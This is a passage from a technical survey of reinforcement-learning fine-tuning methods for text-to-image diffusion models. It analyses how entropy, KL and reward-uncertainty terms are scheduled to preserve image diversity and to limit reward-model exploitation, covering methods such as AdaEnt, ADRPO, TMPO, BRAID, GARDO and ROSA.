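Researchers have tried varying the weights between denoising steps, between images and over the course of training.

### Between denoising steps

The case for treating steps differently is that early steps determine an image's composition and later ones its detail, as *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) also reports. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this by generating images that shared their first few steps and then diverged. The more steps the images shared, the more alike they were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity.

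*Entropy-Adaptive Diffusion Policy Optimization with Dynamic Step Alignment* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces AdaEnt, which rewards entropy in the early steps and shifts to regularisation in the late ones to favour fidelity to the original distribution. It decides when to shift by estimating the quality of each half-finished image with a small classifier of four convolutional blocks. During fine-tuning, the classifier learns to distinguish between images from the first few steps and images from the last few. It measures how much noise remains, so a clean but ugly picture scores as well as a beautiful one.

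AdaEnt's theory applies the entropy bonus to each denoising step. With entropy weight $\lambda$ and KL weight $\beta$, the optimal step is

$$p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(x_{t-1})}{\beta+\lambda}\right)$$

This is the earlier formula for a whole image, with the reward replaced by $Q$, the value of a half-finished image. $Q$ includes the final reward as well as the entropy and KL terms of all remaining steps.

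Yan and colleagues state that, under their method, global entropy increases through training and entropy decreases during each denoising run. To prove the first property, they compare the end points of training, arguing that an optimal policy trained with the entropy term has higher entropy at every step than one trained without it. However, they treat $Q$ as fixed, although it depends on $\lambda$ at every step except the last.

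A small example shows that the claim can fail for early steps. Suppose the first step chooses between a close-up and a landscape with equal probability. The close-up leads to one finished picture, the landscape leads to 16 equally likely ones, and all 17 have the same reward. Without the entropy term, the first choice stays at 50:50. With $\lambda=\beta$, the landscape becomes four times as likely as the close-up, because its later steps have more entropy. The entropy of the whole run rises from 3 bits to 3.9, but that of the first choice falls from 1 bit to 0.72. The term can thus reduce variety in composition, which it was meant to increase.

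The second property is not especially distinctive, because the entropy of a denoising step depends only on the width of its bell curve, and ordinary samplers already add less noise towards the end. If the sampler fixes the width in advance, the entropy term is constant and so has no effect on training. AdaEnt's KL formula allows the fine-tuned model's width to differ from the pretrained model's, so the term can affect training.

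The classifier also saves computing time. Once it classifies an image as practically clean, training skips the remaining steps. This cut the number of training steps per image from 50 to fewer than 30, mostly in the second half of the run. The classifier and the entropy term together added less than 1% to the computation.

Stopping early does more harm when the finished model generates images. AdaEnt, DDPO and DPOK models were all trained until they reached an aesthetic score of 7. With all 50 steps, AdaEnt kept that score and had an Inception Score of 20.6. The Inception Score combines how recognisable the objects are with how many classes of object appear. With adaptive stopping, AdaEnt's aesthetic score fell to 6.7 and its Inception Score to 17.5. DDPO, cut off at a fixed 32 steps, scored 6.7 and 16.3. The comparison slightly favours AdaEnt, but it doesn't separate the effect of entropy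 from that of a better stopping rule. The Inception Score also barely responds to variety within a class, so a model could score well even if all its dogs looked the same.

DiverseGRPO uses the opposite schedule, penalizing drift only in the early denoising steps. The usual KL penalty for a step is the squared distance between the means predicted by the fine-tuned and reference models, divided by twice the variance of the noise added in that step. The noise is largest at the beginning, so the penalty is weakest there. Under the paper's noise schedule, a given shift in the mean is penalized 81 times less when 90% of the noise remains than when 10% does. DiverseGRPO drops the division, applies the plain squared distance to the first four steps, and removes the penalty from the rest. Training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses ten denoising steps.

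In the ablation, this schedule improved diversity by itself, and adding a bonus for images in small clusters improved it further. The baseline had no KL penalty because the penalty slowed training too much for a direct comparison. The experiment therefore shows that an early penalty is better than no penalty, but not that it is better than a uniform one.

Both schedules focus on early variety but preserve it in different ways. An early penalty keeps the pretrained model's compositions, which protects variety but discourages new layouts. Early entropy allows new layouts but doesn't guarantee that the old ones survive.

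SGPO, a later method by several of AdaEnt's researchers, removes the preference reward from the early steps. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that early actions have little connection with the final score, so rewarding them for it mostly reinforces noise. SGPO divides each run into three stages. The early stage rewards only distance from the starting noise, the middle stage combines the preference reward with an exploration term, and the late stage encourages the image to settle. The middle stage begins when the curve of signal against noise straightens out, and ends when changes in the image's CLIP match to the prompt become steady.

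Yan and colleagues report that SGPO raised reward scores by about 27% and diversity by 8.5%. Without a preference reward in the early steps, training puts less pressure on the model to narrow its range of compositions, so that range may need less protection. This may explain how exploration could move to the middle stage despite the evidence that composition forms early. The SQDF experiments support this explanation, since diversity fell sharply once the reward counted fully in the early steps.

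### Between images

*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) varies the penalty from one image to the next. Its method, ADRPO, replaces the fixed weight $\beta$ with $\beta_0-a$, where $a$ is the image's advantage and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. This weakens the penalty for good images, which lets training move towards them quickly, and strengthens it for poor ones.

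For images, ADRPO works with velocities. A flow model predicts the direction and speed at which a noisy image should change. The trainer takes an image that the model has just generated, mixes it with fresh noise, and calculates the velocity $u$ that would lead straight from the noise to that image. With $v$ for the fine-tuned model's velocity and $v_{\text{pre}}$ for the pretrained model's, the loss is

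$$a\,\lVert v-u\rVert^2+(\beta_0-a)\,\lVert v-v_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is the image's reward minus the average for the same prompt, clipped to lie between −1 and 1, and $\beta_0=1$. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives the velocity that a single image asks for:

$$v=v_{\text{pre}}+\frac{a}{\beta_0}\,(u-v_{\text{pre}})$$

With a fixed weight $\beta$ in place of $\beta_0-a$, the fraction would be $a/(a+\beta)$. The table compares the two fractions for $\beta=\beta_0=1$. A value of 1 means moving all the way to the image's own velocity, and a negative value means moving away from it.

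| Advantage | Fixed penalty | ADRPO |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −0.9 | −9 | −0.9 |
| −1 | no minimum | −1 |

Under the fixed penalty, a poor image can push the model away without limit. ADRPO keeps this push proportional to the advantage and responds more strongly to good images. A real network averages over many images, which softens the extremes, but limiting the push is probably a large part of why ADRPO trains stably.

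Fan and colleagues tested ADRPO on Stable Diffusion 3, using CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt as the reward. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, and with an earlier online method that weights images by reward and uses a fixed penalty. They measured diversity as the mean distance between images' CLIP features.

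| Model | CLIP score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.3 | 5.1 | 0.97 |
| DPO | 31.3 | 4.8 | 1.48 |
| Reward weighting, fixed penalty | 31.4 | 3.9 | 1.22 |
| ADRPO | 33.0 | 5.1 | 1.61 |

ADRPO reached the highest reward and kept the diversity of the pretrained model. With three runs per method, the standard errors of the diversity figures are between 0.4 and 0.5. Its diversity lead over DPO could therefore be due to chance, while its lead over the fixed-penalty method is about twice the standard error of that difference. The fixed-penalty method also never pushes the model away from poor images, because its weights cannot be negative. Since the two methods differ in both their penalty and their treatment of poor images, the adaptive penalty may explain only part of ADRPO's advantage.

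ADRPO has no term for uncertainty or novelty. In the group of nine As and one B, A's advantage is +0.01 and B's is −0.09, so the penalty weights are 0.99 and 1.09. The model still moves away from B, whether or not anyone has checked B's score. An image that scores highly because of an error in the reward model gets a weaker penalty than usual.

The rule also depends on the scale of the advantages. In the language-model version, $\beta_0$ is 0.04 and the clipping range is ±0.04, whereas GRPO's normalised advantages are typically around 1 in size. Nearly every output therefore hits a limit, so the rule removes the penalty for outputs above the group's mean and doubles it for those below. If a trainer applied this version to the same ten images, every A would have a weight of zero and B a weight of 0.08. The average weight would fall from 0.04 to 0.008, removing most of the protection against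 collapse.

### Over the course of training

SEIKO's bonus fades as ratings accumulate but ignores how often the model already makes an image, while an entropy bonus depends on rarity and ignores the ratings. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, use an objective that combines the two:

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\hat r(x)+\sigma(x)\sqrt{-2\ln q(x)}\right]$$

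Here $\hat r(x)$ is the predicted reward, $\sigma(x)$ is its uncertainty, and $q(x)$ is the model's own probability of producing $x$. The bonus is large only for outputs that are both uncertain and rare. When the ratings leave no uncertainty, only the predicted reward remains.

The formula, which comes from earlier work, approximates Thompson sampling, a strategy that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given what the learner knows. Suppose A has a predicted reward of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and B has 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5. If these are the means and standard deviations of independent bell curves, B has a 42% chance of being better than A. Without a KL penalty, the formula gives B a share of 52%. The table shows what happens if ratings keep confirming both predictions and uncertainty shrinks as in the SEIKO example.

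| Ratings of A | Ratings of B | Uncertainty of A | Uncertainty of B | B's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 52% |
| 24 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 45% |
| 24 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 34% |
| 624 | 624 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5% |

In the situation of the first row, the garbled picture D, with a reward of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, would appear about once in five million images, compared with 0.7% of images under the plain entropy bonus. With entropy weighted by uncertainty, the model therefore rarely generates images that people have already rejected. In the limit, however, it makes only A, as in ordinary reward maximisation.

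ToSFIT alternates between collecting ratings and updating the generator, much as SEIKO does. It fits a Gaussian process, a reward model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction, to all ratings so far. It then updates the generator with one or more gradient steps on the objective before sending out the next outputs for rating. Menet and colleagues prove a regret bound with two parts. One grows roughly with the square root of the number of ratings, and the other sums how far the generator is from the exact optimum in each round. ToSFIT therefore starts from a pretrained model, which should already be near good outputs, and changes it slowly. In one of their tests, a high learning rate sped up progress at first, but the model then forgot what it had learned in pretraining and stopped improving.

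The ToSFIT experiments used only language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to write answers to customer questions, design heat-stable proteins and design quantum circuits. The baselines included a version that maximised the predicted reward alone and one with a plain entropy bonus. ToSFIT found better outputs than either in all three tasks, averaged over 25 runs. This is good evidence for weighting entropy by uncertainty, since the baselines used the same reward model. The score was based on the best output found so far, so it measures how well the search succeeded, not how varied the model's outputs are or how good they typically are.

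The formula would need to be adapted for images. A denoising model can't compute $q(x)$ by multiplying the probabilities of successive words, as a language model can. A continuous image also has a probability density instead of a probability, and a density can exceed one, which would make the quantity under the square root negative.

### Matching probabilities to rewards

*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate bonus. It trains the model to generate each output with a probability proportional to $\exp(bR)$, where $R$ is the output's reward and $b$ sets how strongly the reward counts. With $b=2$, the paper's final value, A and B should appear in a ratio of $e^{0.2}$ to 1, so B would make up about 45% of the two. This is the same target as reward maximisation with an entropy bonus of weight $1/b$ and no KL penalty. It has the same weakness, since the model would also generate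 the garbled picture D about 17% of the time.

For each prompt, TMPO generates 27 images and compares two sets of shares within this group. One share, $s_i$, is what the rewards call for, and the other, $p_i$, is based on the probability of the denoising path that led to image $i$:

$$a_i=\log s_i-\log p_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp(bR_i)}{\sum_j\exp(bR_j)},\qquad p_i=\frac{P(\text{path}_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{path}_j)}$$

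Training then uses $a_i$ as the advantage. The average of the advantages, weighted by $s_i$, is the KL divergence of $p$ from $s$, which is zero only when the two sets of shares agree. Li and colleagues conclude that TMPO covers every kind of good image, because the advantage of an output grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

This argument has a gap for images that have become rare, because a group without B provides no information about B, as in GRPO.

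A path's probability also doesn't indicate how common its image is. Each random step adds Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, so the step's probability depends only on the size of the random draw. B is rare because few paths lead to it, but each of those paths is as probable as a typical path to A. A draw is as likely as its opposite, so $\log p_i$ has no effect on average on the first update after the images are generated.

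The effect on a single group is also tiny. TMPO averages the log-probability of a step over all the numbers that represent the image, about 65,000 for the generator in these tests, so $\log p_i$ typically varies by about 0.005 within a group. The reward gap between A and B contributes 0.2. In the group of nine As and one B, A's advantage is about +0.02 and B's is −0.18. If $p_i$ measured how often the model made each kind of image, B's advantage would be positive, because its share of 10% is below the target of 45%.

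TMPO nevertheless preserved diversity well in the experiments. In a toy problem, it covered every rewarded cluster of points, while GRPO collapsed onto one even with a KL penalty. The table shows results from fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev, a large flow model, on PickScore. Diversity here is the mean distance between the images' features in DINOv2, an image-recognition network.

| Model | PickScore | Diversity | Seconds per training iteration |
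|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 22.60 | 0.214 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 24.21 | 0.209 | 108.9 |
| GARDO | 23.96 | 0.212 | 112.7 |
| TMPO | 24.28 | 0.252 | 68.3 |
| TMPO with 27 separate runs | 24.11 | 0.245 | 123.7 |

TMPO's speed comes from how it generates images. A run splits into three at each of three points, producing 27 images that share many of their steps. Training needs gradients only for the random steps at the splits. When the 27 images came from separate runs, TMPO was slower than Flow-GRPO.

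The source of the extra diversity is less clear. One possible source is that TMPO doesn't divide rewards by their spread. GRPO gives B an advantage of −3 in the example group, so TMPO pushes B down only about one-seventeenth as strongly, and any KL penalty has more relative influence. The main text attributes the diversity to the objective alone, but the appendix adds a KL penalty to the loss, and the list of hyperparameters doesn't include its weight.

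One ablation also fits this explanation. Keeping $b$ at 1 instead of raising it to 2 makes the target flatter, which should have increased diversity, but diversity stayed at 0.250 and PickScore fell to 23.89. No ablation isolated the contribution of matching by combining the same sampling and KL penalty with an ordinary reward advantage.

### Which conflicts a schedule can remove

The conflict between exploring and reproducing good images is temporary, and uncertainty-weighted entropy removes it if the uncertainty estimates are sound. Exploration then stops where the ratings already make the reward clear enough and continues elsewhere. If the estimates are too low, exploration ends too soon, so Menet and colleagues increase the fitted uncertainty by a constant factor. The trainer still has to choose this one weight.

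When the reward model is learned from ratings, as in SEIKO, a trainer could also completely separate exploration from optimizing the preference reward. The trainer would use one copy of the generator to explore and collect ratings, then discard that copy and fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the final reward model, without a bonus. This requires another fine-tuning run but no more ratings.

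No schedule can remove the conflict between reward and variety, because if B really scores less than A, generating B more often lowers the average reward. AdaEnt sets the trade-off through the entropy weight and the point at which it shifts to regularisation, ADRPO through $\beta_0$ and the scale of the reward, and TMPO through $b$ and the weight of its KL penalty.

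## When uncertainty should count against an image

An uncertainty bonus is useful because ratings can correct a wrong reward estimate. SEIKO and ToSFIT send uncertain outputs for rating during training, but many fine-tuning runs have no such step. Instead, the trainer freezes an existing reward model and optimises its score for thousands of updates. Nobody rates the unfamiliar images, so their reward uncertainty never shrinks, however often the generator makes them.

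### The same bonus with a frozen reward model

In the two-image example, the reward model predicts 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, with uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose A's prediction is right, but people would give B only 0.2. The table shows the optimal policies at $\beta=0.1$ when the trainer adds the uncertainty to the reward, ignores it or subtracts it. The last column shows the results if people would instead give B 0.8.

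| Objective | B's share | True mean reward if B deserves 0.2 | True mean reward if B deserves 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 10% | 0.560 | 0.620 |
| predicted reward only | 3.9% | 0.584 | 0.608 |
| plus uncertainty | 69% | 0.324 | 0.738 |
| minus uncertainty | 0.07% | 0.600 | 0.600 |

If B's true reward is 0.2, the bonus leaves the model far worse than before fine-tuning. This fits He and colleagues' definition of reward hacking in *GARDO*, in which a policy optimal for the proxy reward has a lower true reward than the reference model. Without the bonus, the same reward model would have improved the generator slightly.

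If B is equally likely to deserve 0.2 or 0.8, the bonus gives an average of 0.531 and the penalty 0.600. The bonus does better once ratings are collected. Suppose that after 24 ratings the prediction for B is correct and its bonus equals A's. The optimal policy then makes B 0.2% of the time if it deserves 0.2, and 45% of the time if it deserves 0.8. The average over the two cases is 0.645, which is higher than the penalty's 0.600, so exploring was worth the temporary loss.

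A further reason for caution with a frozen reward model is that optimisation favours overestimated images even without a bonus. If 100 unrated images all have a true score of 0.5, and their prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest prediction will be about 1.0 on average. That is well above A's 0.6, so a strongly optimised generator will make that image.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under a KL penalty, an error of $e(x)$ in the reward multiplies an output's probability by $\exp(e(x)/\beta)$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. At $\beta=0.1$, the overestimate of 0.3 for B multiplies B's odds relative to A by about 20. The bonus adds another 0.4 to the gap, which raises the factor to about 1,100.

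The factor grows exponentially as $\beta$ falls, but the loss of true reward need not, although they conclude that it does. Without a bonus, the loss compared with training on the true reward falls from 0.015 at $\beta=0.1$ to 0.0003 at $\beta=0.02$, because A still has the higher predicted score. With the bonus, B has the higher total, and the loss rises from 0.28 to 0.40.

*PAST* claims the opposite, that exploration rewards during denoising reduce reward hacking. Its bonus rewards distance from the starting noise rather than uncertainty about the score, so it does not specifically favour the reward model's errors. The evidence is a set of sample images, some of which come from training on the exploration reward alone, where there was no preference reward to exploit.

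### Subtracting uncertainty when only old ratings exist

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, study the case in which a trainer has a fixed set of ratings and cannot collect more. Their method, BRAID, has almost the same objective as SEIKO, but with the opposite sign on the uncertainty. Its optimum is

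$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x)-u(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The trainer can again calculate $u$ from gaps among the rated images or from a bootstrap ensemble. With an ensemble, BRAID uses the lowest prediction, while SEIKO uses the highest. In the earlier example with four reward models, SEIKO scores the unfamiliar image higher, 7.0 to 6.2, and BRAID scores the familiar one higher, 5.9 to 4.5.

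BRAID needs both the uncertainty penalty and the KL penalty. The KL penalty keeps the generator close to images that the pretrained model can make, but people may have rated only some kinds of these images. The uncertainty penalty discourages the unrated kinds, but it doesn't directly measure whether an image looks natural.

The regret guarantee explains the change of sign. Suppose, as for SEIKO, that $|\hat r(x)-r(x)|\le u(x)$ for every image the pretrained model can make. The penalised reward is then never higher than the true reward, and is lower by at most $2u(x)$. Let $\hat J(q)$ be the penalised version of $J(q)$, the true mean reward minus the KL term. For the fine-tuned model $\hat p$ and any competitor $\pi$,

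$$J(\hat p)\ \ge\ \hat J(\hat p)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi)-2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[u(x)]$$

The middle step holds because $\hat p$ maximises $\hat J$. SEIKO's bound contains the uncertainty of the images its own models make, and rating those images reduces that uncertainty. BRAID's bound contains the uncertainty of the competitor's images, which is low only if the old ratings already cover them. In the two-image example, BRAID can fall at most 0.2 short of a generator that always makes A. For a generator that always makes B, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

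Uehara and colleagues tested BRAID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 255,490 photographs that the LAION aesthetic predictor had scored. They trained a smaller network on these scores and fine-tuned the generator on its predictions. For the final evaluation, a vision-language model checked whether each image showed the animal in the prompt. If it did, the image received its LAION score. If not, it received zero. The table shows the baseline at four checkpoints. This baseline has the same KL weight as BRAID but no uncertainty penalty.

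| Model | Mean score | Images without the requested animal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.79 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 6.23 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 6.87 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 6.48 | 50 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.20 | 389 of 400 |

The KL penalty alone did not stop the collapse. The learned reward grew quickly during training, so the trainer would have needed true ratings to know when to stop. BRAID scored higher than the KL penalty alone with either uncertainty estimate. The improvement is easier to explain for the ensemble version, because the appendix lists a coefficient of only 0.001 for the feature-based penalty. If the code follows the paper's formula, that penalty is at most 0.001 times the length of an image's feature vector, which is probably far less than the differences between aesthetic scores. The authors also used a limited number of true evaluations to choose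 penalty strengths and stopping points, so the tests were not completely offline.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) covers both optimism and pessimism about uncertainty with one objective for language models. The objective fits a reward model to human comparisons and includes an extra term for the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could reach under that model. A positive sign on this term favours reward models with a high reachable value, which suits training with new comparisons, while a negative sign favours those with a low one, which suits a fixed dataset. Scores must also average zero under a chosen reference distribution, so that shifting every score equally cannot raise or lower the extra term.

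Molecule designers face the same problem, because generators readily produce molecules that the scoring model can't score reliably. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) builds predictive uncertainty into the reward. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) compares treating uncertainty as a separate objective with using it to scale the policy updates. Making smaller updates for uncertain molecules is a weaker safeguard. If an overestimated molecule has the highest score and there is no KL penalty, smaller updates slow the policy's move towards that molecule but don't prevent it.

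When a trainer has a single frozen reward model instead of an ensemble, one option is to test how the score responds to small changes in the image. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces an image's score with the lowest score among slightly altered versions of it. This removes narrow peaks, where a tiny change to the image would lower the score sharply. Sharper scores correlated with lower human preference (−0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). The method cannot detect an error that affects all similar images equally, such as a general preference for oversaturated colours.

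### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty to the images whose scores look least trustworthy and lets training move freely towards the rest. It optimises one reward, such as the legibility of text, and uses the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward as auxiliary models. For each of the three, let $w(x)$ be the share of images in the batch that $x$ outscores. The uncertainty is

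$$U(x)=w_{\text{optimised}}(x)-\frac{w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)+w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)}{2}$$

The ranks make the three scores comparable although their scales differ. Here are three made-up images from a batch trained for legible text:

| Image | Rank for legibility | Aesthetic rank | ImageReward rank | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible sign, noisy picture | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Legible sign, good picture | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
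| Misspelt sign, good picture | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The models' scores differ as much for the misspelt sign as for the noisy picture, but only the noisy picture gets a high $U$. The formula therefore measures suspected overestimation, the kind of error that leads to reward hacking. It can also flag a correct score. For example, a plain white sign with perfect lettering deserves a high legibility score but may still get a low score from the aesthetic predictor.

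At first, GARDO applies the KL penalty to the 10% of images with the highest $U$. The penalty pulls the denoising steps that produced these images back towards the reference model. Unlike BRAID's penalty, it does not lower their reward, and training still reinforces them if their advantage is positive.

The proportion rises by a tenth when the batch's mean $U$ exceeds every value from the last 20 epochs, and falls by a tenth when it is below all of them. If no two images have the same score, the ranks under every reward model have the same average, so the mean $U$ is zero. It falls below zero only when images tie under the optimised reward, as they often do when many contain perfectly spelt text. If the code follows the formula, the proportion therefore depends on how many images tie rather than on distrust.

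GARDO resets its reference model whenever the current model diverges from it by more than a small threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. A run of 2,000 updates therefore uses at least 20 reference models, so the penalty limits how quickly the generator changes but not how far it can eventually move.

The last part of GARDO rewards variety. It measures the distance $d_i$ from each image to its nearest neighbour in the group, using features from the image-recognition network DINOv3, and changes the advantages to

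$$A_i'=\begin{cases}A_i\,d_i & \text{if } A_i>0\\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A below-average image gains nothing from being unusual. This avoids a problem with methods that multiply the reward itself by diversity. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows that these methods can score an even mixture of good and worthless outputs higher than a model that almost always makes the same good one.

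But GARDO's rule does not protect a good image that scores slightly below the others. In the group of nine As and one B, the copies of A have a distance of zero, so their positive advantages disappear. B keeps its advantage of −3, and training still makes it rarer. If B scored slightly above A, it would keep its full advantage of +3 at a distance of 1, and training would still make A rarer.

Typical distances are well below 1, so unless the code rescales them, multiplying by them shrinks all positive advantages, and shrinks those of common images most. He and colleagues, however, describe this step as amplifying the advantages of diverse images.

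### What the GARDO experiments found

The main experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO. One task was GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. Image quality and diversity were measured on DrawBench, a separate set of 200 prompts. Training did not use PickScore or HPSv3, a newer version of HPSv2. The table shows results after 2,000 updates. Diversity is the mean distance between DINOv3 features.

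| Model | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| same, with KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

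GARDO learned the task as well as GRPO without a penalty did, and lost much less image quality. GRPO with a uniform penalty preserved even more quality but learned the task more slowly. GARDO's PickScore and HPSv3 scores were still slightly below those of the pretrained model, so it reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

The diversity step raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95 without lowering the GenEval score, and all the quality measures improved. Part of the diversity gain is expected because the same DINOv3 features serve as both the training signal and the diversity measure. When the reward was for legible text, the step raised diversity from 19.89 to 21.60, just below the pretrained model's 21.84.

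He and colleagues also report the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures. Training never maximised these scores directly, but GARDO used both models to choose which images to penalise. PickScore and HPSv3 are therefore better evidence of general quality.

GARDO's ablations do not show how much the uncertainty estimate contributes, because the version without the diversity step still combines selective penalties with reference updates. One useful control would penalise a random 10% of images. Another would penalise every image at a weight of 0.004, which is the average weight when GARDO applies 0.04 to a tenth of the images.

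A counting test supports the claim that GARDO helps the generator discover new images. Models fine-tuned on prompts for one to nine objects had to draw ten. GRPO succeeded 28% of the time without a penalty and 9% with a uniform penalty at GARDO's weight of 0.04, while GARDO succeeded 38% of the time. The pretrained model succeeded 1% of the time.

GARDO did not preserve diversity as well with a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT. After 400 updates, it reached a GenEval score of 0.95, compared with 0.72 for a uniform penalty, and HPSv3 rose to 12.17. Diversity fell to 14.57, which was higher than the 13.87 with the uniform penalty but a third below the pretrained model.

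### Variety as a response to uncertainty

A bonus and a penalty both turn uncertainty into a correction to each image's score. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a learner who is unsure which reward is right should produce several different outputs. Their objective, ROSA, draws a reward function $R$ from a distribution $\rho$ of plausible ones and scores a set of $n$ outputs by its best member:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_1,\dots,x_n\sim q}\left[\max_i R(x_i)\right]$$

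With this choice of maximum, the objective is the same as ReMax, which Onoda and colleagues used to derive MultiMaxPO. In their work, the uncertainty was about different users' tastes. ROSA also applies the objective to errors in the reward model.

Suppose A certainly deserves 0.6, and B is equally likely to deserve 0.2 or 0.8. Two As are worth 0.6 and two Bs are worth 0.5 on average. One of each is worth 0.7, because the better image scores 0.6 in one case and 0.8 in the other. If B has share $q$ and $n=2$, the objective is

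$$0.6(1-q)^2+0.7\cdot2q(1-q)+0.5q^2=0.6+0.2q-0.3q^2$$

which is highest at $q=1/3$. The next table compares this with an uncertainty bonus and a penalty at $\lambda=1$, all without a KL penalty.

| Objective | B's share | Mean reward of one image | Mean reward of the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| minus uncertainty | 0% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| ROSA | 33% | 0.567 | 0.633 |
| plus uncertainty | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

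ROSA makes B because B might be the better image. If B's reward could only be 0.4 or 0.59, it would never beat A, and ROSA would not make it. An uncertainty bonus with a large enough weight would still favour B. ROSA also doesn't make the garbled picture D as long as every plausible reward function ranks it below A. Once ratings show which image is better, ROSA makes only that one, so its output stays varied only while the uncertainty lasts.

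The advantage depends on someone choosing the best image from the set. A user who sees only one image gets 0.567 on average and would do better with a model that always makes A. GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that ROSA obtains diversity without sacrificing expected reward holds in their main theorem, where several equally likely reward functions each accept a different output and the unique optimum makes all these outputs equally often. The claim fails when the probabilities are unequal. In the earlier example, where users split 60 to 40 between A and B, a single image from the optimal mixture at $n=2$ satisfies its user 52% of the time, compared with 60% for always making A.

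The set size also determines how much influence an unlikely reward function has. Suppose three functions have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. By the paper's formula, the output that only the third accepts gets no share at $n=2$ but 24% at $n=8$. If the third function is wrong, that 24% share is a mistake.

In the main test of unreliable rewards, a two-billion-parameter language model learned mathematics from eight judges per problem. Each judge accepted one answer, and six, three or only one of the eight accepted the right one. ROSA was more robust to wrong judges than ordinary policy gradients or two cautious baselines. One baseline used the judges' lowest score, and the other used their mean score minus the standard deviation.

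The test is especially hard for the cautious baselines. The lowest score is zero for every answer whenever any judge is wrong, so it provides no training signal. When three judges are correct, the right answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Its penalised score is therefore negative, while an answer that no judge accepts scores zero. The result shows that cautious scoring can suppress a correct minority view. It does not show how ROSA would perform with image reward models, whose scores are continuous and whose errors often coincide.

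### When reward models are wrong together

BRAID's ensemble, GARDO and ROSA all rely on disagreement between reward models. If three models all predict 0.5 for image B but people would give it 0.2, the models don't disagree, so the overestimate remains.

Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking in language models but do not eliminate it, because their members make similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. The theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains the remaining errors. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, and training approaches the policy that is optimal for the models' shared average. If that average is wrong, adding more models of the same kind does not help.

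Image reward models share at least one such weakness: they can fail to penalize visible defects. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a generator on a preference reward, two prompt-matching rewards and a combination of these. Every version produced distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs. They also tested reward models on 202 pairs of images in which only one image had visible defects. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 133 pairs, but the aesthetic predictor scored the defective one higher in 118. GARDO uses both types of model to detect untrustworthy scores, so it may miss many such defects.

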